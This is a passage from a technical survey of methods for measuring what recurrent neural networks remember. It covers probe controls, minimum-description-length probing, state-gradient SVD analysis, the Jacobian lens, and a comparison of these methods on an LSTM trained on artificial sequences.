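Random labels for each word are also a poor control for memory probes, since what a state should hold often changes from step to step. *Refit the Probe* (2026) instead assigns the whole series of labels from one sequence to another. The false labels then change over time as real ones do but have no connection to the input. This control has been run on Mamba, a recurrent model, and on Transformers, the attention-based networks behind most language models. On sequences of brackets, the real probes reached an accuracy of 1.000, while the control probes stayed near 0.242, the accuracy expected from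 knowing only the position in the sequence. The tasks were artificial, but studies of recurrent memory need this kind of control.

A single shuffled run isn't enough, because control scores vary between runs. *Refit the Probe* used ten shuffles. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares its probes with both random labels and random directions, and measures each result against the spread of the control scores. A probe that scores five points above the average control is weak evidence if control scores often differ from each other by ten.

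### Labels that follow something simpler

Lakretz and colleagues balanced their sentences so that a probe for phrase depth couldn't succeed by detecting a word's position. Where balancing isn't possible, a control can measure how much of a probe's score the simpler property explains. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Transplants of early states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position in the reasoning.

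It therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, are not recurrent, but the control would work just as well on the states of an LSTM.

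The wording of the text could also explain a probe's score. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* trained a classifier on short strings of characters from the text, without access to the model's states. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls for the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences, alongside a test with random labels.

For memory, the natural baseline is a classifier that sees only the current word and its position in the sentence. If it predicts "plural" after "cabinet" as accurately as the probe does, the probe's score is no evidence that the state remembers "keys". In the drone study, the equivalent baseline would predict the old position from the present one.

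### Properties the network never needed

A property can pass all these checks without mattering to the network's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained bidirectional LSTMs to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For some networks, they kept only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. For others they used the same number of ordinary pairs. They then trained probes on the sentence vectors, with these accuracies in per cent, where guessing gives 50:

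| Property | Ordinary training | Property held constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of main verb | 80.4 | 78.4 |
| Number of subject | 81.5 | 78.9 |
| Number of object | 72.7 | 72.8 |

Much of this information came from word embeddings pretrained on other text. When the networks learned their embeddings from scratch, the scores for tense fell to 63.9 and 62.9, still above chance and almost equal.

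The automatic rule for tense agreed with an existing set of labels only 89 per cent of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably slipped through the filter. But Ravichander and colleagues also ran an artificial task that avoids this problem. The network had to judge whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter, and half the strings, chosen at random, also contained a "c". The "c" had no bearing on the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. A large state has room for information the task doesn't require. When they made the state smaller, the probe did worse, though the network did the task equally well.

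Controls on the probe can't show that a network ignores a property, because the property is still in the state for the probe to detect. Ravichander and colleagues got a suitable comparison by retraining the network on data where the property is useless, but this is hardly practical for a large language model. Without retraining, researchers have to change the state and watch the output, as Giulianelli and colleagues did. Ravichander and colleagues still recommend probes for finding out what a representation contains, for example before reusing it for another task.

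### Counting the effort

A probe's accuracy doesn't show how much data the probe needed or how complex it had to be. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, account for both by treating the probe as a way to compress labels. Suppose Alice has a set of states with their labels, Bob has only the states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If there are K possible labels, sending n of them without a probe takes n log₂ K bits.

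In the "online" version, Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels this way. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block. The probe's predictions let her send the next block in fewer bits, after which both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total length is:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ₊₁)

Here xᵢ₊₁ and yᵢ₊₁ are the states and labels in block i + 1, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to those labels.

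Sending singular or plural labels for 1,000 states takes 1,000 bits without a probe. With one, Alice first sends 100 labels at one bit each. If the probe trained on those labels gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 every time, the other 900 take 0.152 bits each, and the total is about 237 bits. If the labels are harder to learn and the probability is only 0.6, the total is about 763 bits. The second code is longer because its probe learns more slowly, even if more training would eventually bring both probes to the same accuracy.

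A "variational" version sends the probe's weights as well:

L = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p(y | x)]

α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The first term measures how far β has moved from α, which is the cost of describing the probe. The second is the average cost of the labels when the weights come from β. A complicated probe is expensive to send, however accurate it is.

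Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a larger probe and got these results for the real and control tasks:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Online code, real | Online code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First LSTM layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second LSTM layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

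On the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate for random labels than for real ones, but the code for the random labels was much longer. Ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order for eight of ten probe designs on this layer, while ranking them by code length never did.

Code length is a better measure than accuracy, but it doesn't replace the other checks. If a label follows position in the sentence, a probe that detects only position will also give a short code. An untrained baseline is still necessary. For labelling grammatical relations between words, the online code was 175 kilobits long with the embeddings, 106 with an untrained first layer and 74 with the trained one, so most of the reduction came from random connections alone.

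The two versions can also give conflicting results. When the task was to tell whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly shorter for an untrained second layer than for the trained one, but the online code was longer for the untrained layer. The formulas treat examples as independent, so each block should contain whole sentences, for the same reason that training and test sets should.

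### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel and colleagues reject the idea of restraining probes at all. They define the information that a representation R holds about a property T as their mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the representation, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left afterwards. No probe can bring its average loss, written H_q(T | R), below H(T | R), so every probe gives a lower bound:

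I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

The probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound on how much information the representation contains about the property, however complex the probe is. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the information was in the representation or the probe "learned the task", because a probe can only learn to predict the property from information the representation contains.

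The argument is sound, but Pimentel and colleagues themselves show that it has an awkward consequence. If every sentence produces different representations, the representations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do, whatever the network has learned. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of language and reveal nothing about the network.

They therefore compared BERT, a Transformer language model, with embeddings that ignore context. For part of speech, BERT gave a higher estimate in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations, it added at most 12 per cent.

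In the one-unit network described earlier, memory shrinks by at least half at every step. With exact arithmetic, a perfect probe could in many cases still recover a word from twenty steps back, and judged by the probe's score, the network would have forgotten nothing. Yet the trace of that word would be far too small to affect a prediction. A useful definition of memory therefore has to include how easily the rest of the network could extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues accept that this "ease of extraction" matters and call for a rigorous definition, but they don't offer one. Code length is a reasonable candidate, though it measures how easily the probe can extract the information, which may differ from how easily the network can.

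The choice between a linear and a non-linear probe sometimes matters little. *GENEB* (2026) compared linear probes with probes that had a 256-unit hidden layer on 11 models of genetic sequences and 13 tasks. The hidden layer raised the average score by only 0.011, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the ranking of the models held up. The choice mattered more in one analysis of Mamba in *Refit the Probe*, where the linear probe scored 0.804 and the non-linear one 0.852. Running both takes little compute, and code length or selectivity can help show whether a gap comes from the state or from the larger probe's capacity to learn.

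### When a low score misleads

A linear probe can miss a property that the state holds in a non-linear form, as may have happened with the Basque verbs. Hewitt and Liang found a similar gap when they trained probes to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. A simple probe that multiplied pairs of states together was right 89.0 per cent of the time, compared with 93.9 per cent for one with two hidden layers. The larger probe was less selective, so part of the gain may come from what the probe learned in training rather than from what the states encode.

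A probe trained on too little data can also miss information that is there. With 1 per cent of the labels, the probe on Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM scored 74.5 per cent, below the 81.8 per cent from looking up the current word's usual tag. Words were unusually easy to identify from this network's states, but the probe had too few examples to learn how to map them to tags. Pimentel and colleagues had the same problem in Turkish, where BERT seemed to contain 4.2 per cent less information about part of speech than embeddings that ignore context. This is impossible in theory, and they attribute it to the limited training data.

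The scale of the numbers in the state can also hinder a probe. *Lost in State Space* (2026) trained probes on the final recurrent state of the 130-million-parameter Mamba model. The probes gave the majority answer every time, so they scored exactly 0, where 0 again means chance. Hossain and colleagues rebuilt most of a 128-token text from the final state of a Mamba model of that size, so the probes' score doesn't show that the state was empty.

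*Lost in State Space* also found that the model's vectors for unrelated sentences were nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, where 1 means the same direction. If the raw states are also nearly parallel, the differences between sentences are tiny compared with what the states share. An obvious first remedy would be to subtract the average state and rescale the remainder before training the probe.

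A low score from one linear probe shows only that this probe, with this amount of data, didn't find the property at this point in the network. If larger probes, trained on more data and on rescaled states, also fail to find it, the property is much more likely to be absent. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can then be more informative than a positive one, since a network can't use what its state doesn't contain.

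### What the labels leave out

All these checks start from a labelled property. Better controls make a probe's result for that property more trustworthy, but they can't add missing labels or correct bad ones.

Sometimes the labels are too expensive. Ravfogel and colleagues note that grammatical annotation requires human experts. They trained their Basque network on 935,730 unannotated sentences, while the annotated collection they used for one analysis had 5,173 training sentences. More money would help, and so can choosing a property that doesn't need expert annotation. For example, the form of a verb reveals the number of its subject, so ordinary text already contains labels for agreement. Ravfogel and colleagues add that expert labels also tie the test to one linguistic theory, a problem that buying more labels doesn't solve.

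In other cases, the property doesn't fit into labels. Verwimp and colleagues give the example of "spring", which means one thing in "spring is my favorite season" and another in "spring tide". If every "spring" gets the label "season", a state that has correctly kept the other meaning counts as an error. Labelling each occurrence by hand would fix this but take more work.

It wouldn't fix their other example, the difference between positive and negative words, because "moderate" and "ok" are neither. Forcing them into one class penalises a probe for a distinction the network may be right not to make. Leaving them out raises the score but hides how the network treats words in the middle of the scale. A probe that predicts a rating of how positive each word is would work better, if people can agree on the ratings.

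Verwimp and colleagues avoided such properties and analysed grammatical ones, but these caused problems too. A linear classifier on their word embeddings distinguished singular from plural nouns with 88.2 per cent accuracy, but its accuracy was only 40.8 per cent when choosing among all 34 word classes. They attributed the lower accuracy to the number of classes and the rarity of some of them. Ambiguity probably also contributed, since a word like "love" has the same embedding whether it is a noun or a verb.

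The hardest property to detect is one that nobody has thought of, and a high score can help conceal it. Ravichander and colleagues point out that a successful probe shows that the state contains something correlated with the label, but not what it is or how many such properties there are. For example, a probe trained on "key" and "keys" to detect grammatical number might instead detect whether the subject refers to several things. Researchers could check by testing the probe on "committee", which is singular in form but refers to a group, but they would think to do so only if they already suspected the alternative.

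## Finding remembered directions from gradients, without labels

The state-gradient method of Verwimp and colleagues repeats the gradient calculation over a whole text to find the directions in embedding space that most strongly affect later states on average.

### From derivatives to directions

The method has four steps:

1. Run the network over the text and compute, at every position, the gradient matrix G of the state with respect to the embedding τ steps earlier.
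2. Average these matrices over all positions, separately for each delay. Call the average Ḡ.
3. Rescale Ḡ so that all directions in the embedding space have the same spread.
4. Take the SVD of the result, which gives input directions v, the state directions u they lead to, and the strengths σ.

Verwimp and colleagues averaged over a validation text of 70,000 words, for delays from 0 to 49.

Each G comes from the chain rule, which multiplies together the effects of all the steps between the word and the state. The pattern is easiest to see in a network with a linear update, hₜ = Φₜ hₜ₋₁ + Γₜ xₜ, where x is the input and Φ and Γ are matrices. For an input at step j, *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory* (2026) gives the gradient as:

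G = Φₜ Φₜ₋₁ … Φⱼ₊₁ Γⱼ

In a stable network, the matrices Φ shrink the state, so this gradient decays exponentially as the delay grows. The formula is for fixed Φ and Γ. In Mamba, they depend on the current token, so the full gradient has extra terms.

In an LSTM, the derivatives of each state with respect to the previous one take the place of Φ. These derivatives depend on the gates, which depend on the text, so the same word has a different G in every sentence. Step 2 replaces thousands of these G matrices with one, which causes several of the method's problems.

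### Reading the singular values

The largest singular value, σ₁, is the strongest effect that any step of length 1 in the embedding has on the state, according to the averaged matrix. The sum of all the singular values, Σσ, measures the total effect over all directions. Verwimp and colleagues also track the ratio σ₁/Σσ, which they call selectiveness (unrelated to the selectivity of a probe). The ratio would be 1/64, or about 0.016, if all 64 directions had equal strength, and 1 if only one direction had any effect.

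The ratio should be read together with σ₁. In the earlier two-number example, the singular values were 1 and 0.1, so the ratio was 0.91. If both were 100 times smaller, the ratio would still be 0.91, though almost none of the memory would remain.

If σ₁ and σ₂ are equal, any two perpendicular directions in the plane of v₁ and v₂ fit the matrix equally well. If they are nearly equal, a little noise in the data can rotate the pair. In either case, a researcher should interpret the plane rather than each vector separately. The sign is also arbitrary, because reversing both v and u leaves the matrix unchanged. If v₁ represented grammatical number, for example, the SVD wouldn't determine which end is plural.

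### Putting embedding directions on one scale

If you stretched all the embeddings tenfold along one direction and shrank the weights that read this direction to match, the network's outputs would stay the same, but its gradient along that direction would fall to a tenth. A raw gradient therefore depends partly on an arbitrary scale. Training sets this scale, and it need not be the same in every direction.

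The solution is to measure each step against how much words actually differ. Take an embedding of two numbers that don't correlate with each other and that affect separate directions in the state:

| | Embedding number 1 | Embedding number 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation across words | 4 | 0.5 |
| Effect of a step of 1 on the state | 0.2 | 1 |
| Effect of a step of one standard deviation | 0.8 | 0.5 |

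The raw gradient ranks number 2 first, by a factor of five. But words hardly differ in number 2, so a typical difference between two words affects the state more through number 1.

When the embedding numbers correlate, dividing each one by its own standard deviation isn't enough. Let C be the covariance matrix of the embeddings, after subtracting their mean. The Cholesky decomposition factors it as C = D Dᵀ, where D has only zeros above the diagonal. The rescaled embedding g = D⁻¹e then has the covariance

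D⁻¹ C (D⁻¹)ᵀ = D⁻¹ D Dᵀ (D⁻¹)ᵀ = I

so it varies equally in every direction. Since e = D g, a small step Δg changes the state by Ḡ D Δg. The matrix to decompose is therefore Ḡ D. In the example, D has 4 and 0.5 on its diagonal, which turns effects of 0.2 and 1 into 0.8 and 0.5. A direction v found this way corresponds to the step D v in the original embedding.

In Verwimp and colleagues' main model, normalisation lowered the singular values but hardly changed how they declined with delay. It made a bigger difference to comparisons between models. Before normalisation, σ₁ at delay 0 was 2.66 for a model that had learned its own embeddings and 0.55 for one with embeddings pre-trained on a larger collection of newspaper text. After normalisation, the pre-trained embeddings had the larger and longer-lasting effect.

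The covariance counts each vocabulary word once, so a word that occurs five times weighs as much as "the". This choice is debatable, and weighting words by frequency would give a different D and perhaps a different ranking of directions.

### What LSTM language models retain

The main model was an LSTM with 256 cells, trained on about 900,000 words of newspaper text from the Penn Treebank. Its σ₁ fell quickly with delay, though more slowly than an exponential. The memory also became more selective, and after more than 40 words the five strongest directions made up nearly the whole sum of singular values. Three training runs from different random starting weights gave very similar curves.

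Training accounts for much of this pattern. In the same LSTM with random weights, σ₁ fell exponentially, and the memory became selective more slowly. Verwimp and colleagues conclude that the trained network learned to keep some information longer and drop other information sooner.

They also compared types of network. In a simple Elman-style network, σ₁ dropped below 10⁻¹⁰ within about 20 steps. But this network had barely learned the task. Its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, was 648, compared with 104 for the LSTM. Verwimp and colleagues think its short memory may have caused the poor performance, but the short memory could also be a result of the network's failure to learn. The GRU is a fairer comparison because its perplexity was 108. Its σ₁ lay between those of the LSTM's cell state and hidden state, and its memory became selective more slowly than either. Verwimp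 and colleagues link this to the way the GRU blends old and new information in a single update.

State size had a less regular effect. An LSTM with 128 cells had a weaker, more selective memory than the main model. One with 512 cells was less selective at short delays but more selective at long ones.

A large gradient is not a reliable sign of a good model. Verwimp and colleagues trained the same architecture on 2 million and then, separately, on 100 million words of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model trained on more text was far better, with a perplexity of 42 compared with 112, but its σ₁ faded faster and its selectiveness stopped rising after about ten words. It seems to have spread its long-term memory over more directions, so comparing the models by σ₁ alone would wrongly suggest that it had the worse memory.

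### Rare words and word classes

Averaging the gradients over the occurrences of a word shows how strongly that word affects the state. At delay 0, this strength, measured by σ₁, was at least 3 for 99 per cent of words that occurred fewer than ten times in training, but below 1 for 75 per cent of words that occurred at least 500 times. The effects of rare words also lasted longer. According to fitted exponential curves, the effect of "the" halves about every step and that of "congressional" about every six. Verwimp and colleagues attribute this to meaning, because rare words such as "earthquake" and "plaintiff" give more information about what will follow than "of" or "the" does.

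Part of the difference could come from the averaging. A word that occurs once in the validation text has a single gradient matrix, while the average for "the" covers thousands of matrices from different contexts, which partly cancel where they differ. Frequent words would therefore tend to have a smaller σ₁ even if every occurrence of every word had an equally strong effect. Averaging the same number of occurrences for each word would separate the two explanations.

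The results for word classes are less stable. In the 2018 paper, which did not normalise the gradients, Verwimp and colleagues reported these values of σ₁ at delay 0:

| Word class | Embeddings learned with the model | Pre-trained embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 1.95 | 0.96 |
| Nouns | 1.66 | 0.42 |
| Verbs | 1.65 | 0.48 |
| Adjectives | 1.57 | 0.54 |
| Adverbs | 1.44 | 0.59 |
| Conjunctions and prepositions | 1.44 | 0.54 |

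In the later paper, nouns and verbs ranked first, followed by adjectives, then adverbs and pronouns. Both rankings came with a sensible linguistic explanation. The 2018 explanation was that pronouns help determine the form of the verb, and the 2020 explanation was that nouns and verbs are the pivots of a sentence. Since two different rankings could both be explained, a plausible explanation is weak evidence for a ranking of this kind.

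The finding about pre-trained embeddings also reversed. In 2018, the strongest direction made up 50 per cent of the sum at delay 29 with pre-trained embeddings and 16 per cent without them. In the later paper, the model with pre-trained embeddings had the less selective memory. Normalisation is an obvious reason for both reversals but may not be the only one. The later models also trained on stretches of 200 words instead of 50, and their data no longer had a preprocessing error that doubled the end-of-sentence symbol.

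### The relative memory of a known property

To find out whether grammatical number is among the strong directions, Verwimp and colleagues convert the singular–plural direction to the normalised coordinates and call it d. With d scaled to length 1, its relative memory is:

m = ‖Ḡ d‖ / σ₁

Here Ḡ is the normalised matrix. If d is the best-remembered direction, m is 1, and if the state ignores d, m is 0.

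At delay 0, the strongest noun property was whether a noun is in the genitive ("japan's" versus "japan"), with m close to 0.8. At medium delays, the distinction between common and proper nouns was strongest. Grammatical number was the weakest of the three and faded gradually, though in 2018 it had been slightly stronger than the common–proper distinction at delay 0. Verb properties such as tense scored lower than noun properties.

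The low score for number is compatible with the finding by Giulianelli and colleagues that number is easy to decode from a larger LSTM. Verwimp and colleagues averaged over all nouns, and most nouns in a text are not subjects whose verb has yet to appear. A network that keeps the number of those subjects but drops the number of other nouns would get a low average score. Averaging only over those subjects would be a better test.

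Interpreting a score also requires knowing the score expected by chance. For a random direction in 64 dimensions, the average of ‖Ḡ d‖² is the sum of the squared singular values divided by 64. If five directions had equal strength and the rest had none, m would typically be about √(5/64), or 0.28, for a property the network does not use.

Verwimp and colleagues also measure the cosine similarity between d and the subspace of the five strongest directions, for which a random direction would also give about 0.28. Their values for the comparative and superlative forms of adjectives were 0.34 and 0.26, which are close to that baseline, though they describe them as low.

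Relative memory does require labels, since someone has to list the singular and plural nouns, but it differs from a probe because it measures influence.

### Effects that cancel in the average

Suppose a network's gradient is one of two matrices, depending on the context, and each applies half the time:

| | Effect of input direction 1 | Effect of input direction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Context A | 0.5 | 1 |
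| Context B | 0.5 | −1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0 |

The two input directions affect separate state directions. Direction 2 affects the state twice as strongly as direction 1 in every context, but its effect cancels out in the average across contexts, so the SVD identifies direction 1 as the only remembered direction.

This can easily happen. In the arithmetic task of Hupkes and colleagues, raising the 5 in (10 − (5 + 3)) lowers the running total, while raising it in (10 + (5 + 3)) increases the total. If both kinds of expression are equally common, the average gradient of the total with respect to a number inside the inner brackets is zero, even though the network needs that number to do the task.

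Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, analysed averaged gradients in general. (A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives like G.) For a single delay, their result amounts to:

‖Ḡ v‖ = a(v) × ρ(v)

The average size of v's effect is a(v). The coherence ρ(v) measures how well the effects agree across contexts, from 0 for complete cancellation to 1 for full agreement. In the table, direction 1 has a = 0.5 and ρ = 1, and direction 2 has a = 1 and ρ = 0. A large singular value therefore requires a strong, consistent effect. A small one may indicate a weak effect or a strong effect that varies with context.

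Averaging can also hide how selective a memory is. If the strengths of two directions are 1 and 0.1 in half the contexts and 0.1 and 1 in the other half, both average 0.55. The selectiveness of the average is then 0.5, although it is 0.91 in every context. Ostrow and colleagues checked four open language models, using 768 gradients per model, and found that the singular values of the average differed visibly from those of the individual gradients. The five directions left in the Penn Treebank model after 40 words also describe the average, so the state at any one position may depend on more or fewer directions.

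Effects can cancel less in a trained network than theory predicts. Ostrow and colleagues trained small Transformers on an artificial task in which a separate signal reversed the meaning of one feature half the time. In theory, this feature's effects should have cancelled completely. The feature ranked last, as predicted, but its effects agreed across contexts much more than the theory implied. They took the gradients from inside the network, where earlier processing may already have combined the feature with the signal. Gradients with respect to the raw embedding are taken before any such processing, so they may cancel more.

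### Decomposing before averaging

Decomposing each gradient separately and averaging only the singular values avoids cancellation. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) does something similar for the effect of one state on a later one. It computes the ratio of the largest singular value to a smaller one for many pairs of steps, then takes the median at each delay. In simple networks without gates, this ratio was often very large at long delays, mainly because the smaller singular values became very small. So, at least in simple networks, a recurrent memory can narrow to a few directions even without averaging.

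*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) analyses one prompt at a time, without averaging. It holds the non-linear parts of a language model fixed, which leaves a matrix that maps the input embeddings to the output. In models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, a few singular vectors accounted for most of this matrix, and many of these vectors could be matched to recognisable words. But each prompt has its own decomposition, so finding what a network remembers in general still requires matching directions across prompts.

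### Averaging squared effects

A simpler remedy is to average GᵀG instead of G. For any input direction v,

vᵀ (average of GᵀG) v = average of ‖G v‖²

Squared lengths can't be negative, so they don't cancel when averaged. In the example with contexts A and B, both matrices give squared effects of 0.25 for direction 1 and 1 for direction 2. The square roots of the averages are 0.5 and 1, so direction 2 correctly ranks first. The eigenvectors of the averaged matrix are the input directions, ranked by their average squared effect. Machine-learning researchers call this matrix the average gradient outer product, the name used in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024).

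Comparing the two averages is informative in itself, because

average of ‖G v‖² = ‖Ḡ v‖² + average of ‖(G − Ḡ) v‖²

The last term is the part of the effect that varies with context. If it is small, averaging G lost little. If it is large, v has different effects in different contexts, and a researcher can look for what those contexts have in common.

Averaging GᵀG also has theoretical support that averaging G lacks. Zahm, Constantine and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient-based dimension reduction of multivariate vector-valued functions*, combine GᵀG with the covariance of the inputs, which gives the same ranking as averaging GᵀG after Verwimp and colleagues' normalisation. They prove that if the inputs are normally distributed, the best prediction from the r strongest directions has an average squared error no larger than the sum of the remaining eigenvalues. Word embeddings are a finite set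 of points, so this guarantee doesn't directly apply to them, but it still gives a reason to rank directions this way.

Zahm and colleagues also show how the ranking can fail, using sums of sine waves. In the function sin(x₁) + 0.1 sin(100 x₂), with independent normal inputs of variance 1, the second term accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation. But it rises and falls so fast that its average squared gradient is 88 times that of the first. Keeping only the top-ranked direction would therefore keep x₂ and lose nearly all of the variation. The saturated unit described earlier is the opposite case, because it held a clear memory but had almost no gradient. Squaring the gradients prevents them from cancelling but doesn't solve either problem.

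GᵀG also gives no state directions. Averaging GGᵀ gives them but doesn't show which input direction leads to which state direction. To find this for one input direction v, a researcher can compute G v at many positions and see which state directions the results lie along.

### Words that share a state direction

A separate SVD for each delay can't show whether different words affect the same part of the state. Suppose two earlier words each affect the state with strength 1. If one pushes it along (1, 0) and the other along (0, 1), the state can hold them separately. If both push it along (1, 0), the state holds only their sum. The singular values for each delay are the same in both cases.

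Dobson and Ragni (2026), in *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, detect the difference by placing the gradients for all past inputs side by side in one wide matrix. They then compute its stable rank:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

This is roughly the number of state directions that past inputs affect strongly. In the example, it is 2 when the words move the state in separate directions and 1 when they move it in the same direction. It cannot exceed the number of values in the state.

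In networks with 200 state values, the stable rank levelled off far below 200 as the sequence grew, even when the recurrent weights kept the size of each input's effect steady over 100 steps. Judged only by the size of its gradients, such a network would have seemed to have an excellent memory.

Dobson and Ragni then built a network that moves each input into its own block of the state. Before training, its stable rank kept growing with the length of the sequence. It learned to repeat ten symbols after delays of 100 and 250 steps, which the other two networks did not learn to do. However, its state is close to a list of all its inputs so far, and grows by eight values at every step. The experiment shows that keeping inputs separate helps, but it provides little evidence about networks that have to compress them. Dobson and Ragni did not test LSTMs or GRUs.

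### Quantities the network computes

Suppose a unit adds 1 for every word. A probe could perfectly decode the number of words so far from the unit's value, but the SVD would not reveal this count, because swapping one word for another doesn't change it. If the 1 comes from a constant in the update, the gradient is zero at every delay. If it comes from a component that all the embeddings share, normalisation removes it, because words don't vary along that component.

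The method does better with nesting depth. A unit that tracks depth adds 1 at an opening bracket and subtracts 1 at a closing one. The SVD would find the embedding direction that separates opening from closing brackets and pair it with the state direction for depth. But someone who looked only at the embedding direction would conclude that the state stores individual brackets, when it stores their running total.

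A quantity that depends on combinations of inputs is even harder to find. In the arithmetic task, the sign that applies to the current number depends on all the minus signs in front of the open brackets. Changing one of them to a plus reverses the current sign, but whether the current sign becomes plus or minus depends on the others, so these effects tend to cancel in Ḡ. Averaging GᵀG could show that the minus signs matter, but not that the state combines them into a single sign.

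The state gradient therefore describes memory in terms of properties of individual words. To find a count in an LSTM trained on artificial repeated sequences, Verwimp and colleagues had to train a classifier on labelled counts. With it, they found the count in a five-dimensional subspace of the state.

### From the state to later outputs

Another option is to differentiate later outputs with respect to the state. A count that affects what the network predicts next has such a gradient, wherever the count came from. Researchers have recently used this approach on large language models.

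*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by the AI company Anthropic in 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool for Transformers. The lens averages the derivatives of the model's final layer with respect to an earlier layer, over the current and later positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying this average by the activations (the numbers a layer produces) at some position, then applying the model's output step, gives a ranked list of words that the activations make the model more likely to produce, now or later.

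When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Progress through a task is computed and isn't contained in any single input word.

The Anthropic researchers deliberately average gradients across prompts. A gradient from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with how it is using a concept at that moment, and they want only the general tendency. Averaging helps them by cancelling effects that vary with context, but those effects matter to someone who wants a complete account of what a state retains, so the right average depends on the question.

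The same calculation works for models with a recurrent state, which transformers lack. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, applied it to three generations of Mamba. They averaged the derivatives of the final layer with respect to each layer's recurrent state, without using concept labels. To evaluate the resulting lens, they gave the models prompts that require an unstated intermediate step and checked how highly the lens ranked the missing concept. For example, when asked which country borders the state where the Space Needle stands, a model must identify the place before it can answer "Canada".

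For comparison, they applied the lens to the residual stream, the vector that each layer passes to the next for the current token. The scores for Mamba-2, where 1 is perfect, included:

| Task | Residual stream | Recurrent state |
|---|---|---|
| Several steps of reasoning | 0.475 | 0.557 |
| Order of operations in arithmetic | 0.460 | 0.795 |
| Correcting a typing error | 0.303 | 0.706 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 |

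The recurrent state scored higher on all six kinds of task. In the other Mamba models, the best version of the state lens scored higher on four or five. On poetry, even Mamba-2's state scored only 0.101, about 0.05 above a control that scrambled the order of the numbers in the state.

One advantage of the lens over the SVD of state gradients is that its directions come with names from the model's vocabulary. But this limits the basic form of the lens to concepts that correspond to a single token, so a property such as "the subject was plural" could appear only indirectly, through words like "are". Wang and Reid also cut their fitting texts to 128 tokens, so their averages would not have captured a state direction that affects the output only after several hundred tokens.

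## The two methods compared on the same networks

Language models are poorly suited to comparing probes with state gradients because nobody knows for certain what they should remember. Verwimp and colleagues therefore tried both methods on an LSTM trained on artificial sequences, where the rule that generates the data determines what the network has to remember and for how long.

### An LSTM that repeats old tokens

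The sequences use a vocabulary of ten tokens and come in cycles of 16 tokens. Each cycle opens with one new random token, followed by 15 copies of the token that opened the previous cycle. If one cycle opens with A, the next might be a C and fifteen A's, and the one after that a D and fifteen C's. A network can't predict the opening tokens because they are random, but it can predict the copies if it remembers the previous opening token, and it can predict when a run of copies will end if it counts.

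Verwimp and colleagues trained an LSTM with 50 units on 16 million of these tokens. The network had no embedding layer, so each token entered it as a list of zeros with a single 1. Excluding the opening tokens, the network made only 15 errors in about 161,000 predictions, all on the first copy in a cycle.

They then trained linear probes on the recorded states, with these accuracies in per cent:

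| States given to the probe | Which token is this? | Is it an opening token? | How far into the cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell state | 93 | 93 | 87 |
| Hidden state | 89 | 93 | 80 |
| Cell state, five count directions only | 11 | 93 | 86 |
| Cell state, remaining 45 directions | 93 | 93 | 17 |

The five count directions are those the probe for cycle position relied on most. They hold nearly everything a linear probe can find about the count, but the token can be read from them no better than chance, which is about 10 per cent for ten tokens. The other 45 directions hold the token's identity and little of the count.

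About 93 per cent of all tokens in the data are copies, so a probe that always predicted "copy" would match the score in the middle column. The count is therefore better evidence that the network tracks where a cycle begins.

To track the memory over time, Verwimp and colleagues trained further probes to identify an opening token from the states at later steps. They also computed the gradient of the cell state with respect to that token and summed its singular values. The network needs the token until its last copy, 31 steps later. The probes on the cell state were accurate up to that point and then fell to just above chance. The probes on the hidden state began to fail one step earlier, which makes sense because the hidden state is used for the next prediction, and after the last copy no prediction depends on the old token. The sum of the singular values dropped at multiples of 16 steps,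 and little of it remained after step 32. Both methods therefore show the network discarding the token at the same point.

The two methods agree less closely before that. From step 17 to step 31 the current input is a copy of the opening token, so a probe can identify the token without any memory of its first appearance. The gradient isolates the effect of that first appearance. Its drop at step 16 suggests that the network relies less on the original once the copies arrive, which a probe could not have shown. During the first 16 steps the singular values fell and then rose, which Verwimp and colleagues interpret as the network strengthening the token's influence shortly before it has to use it.

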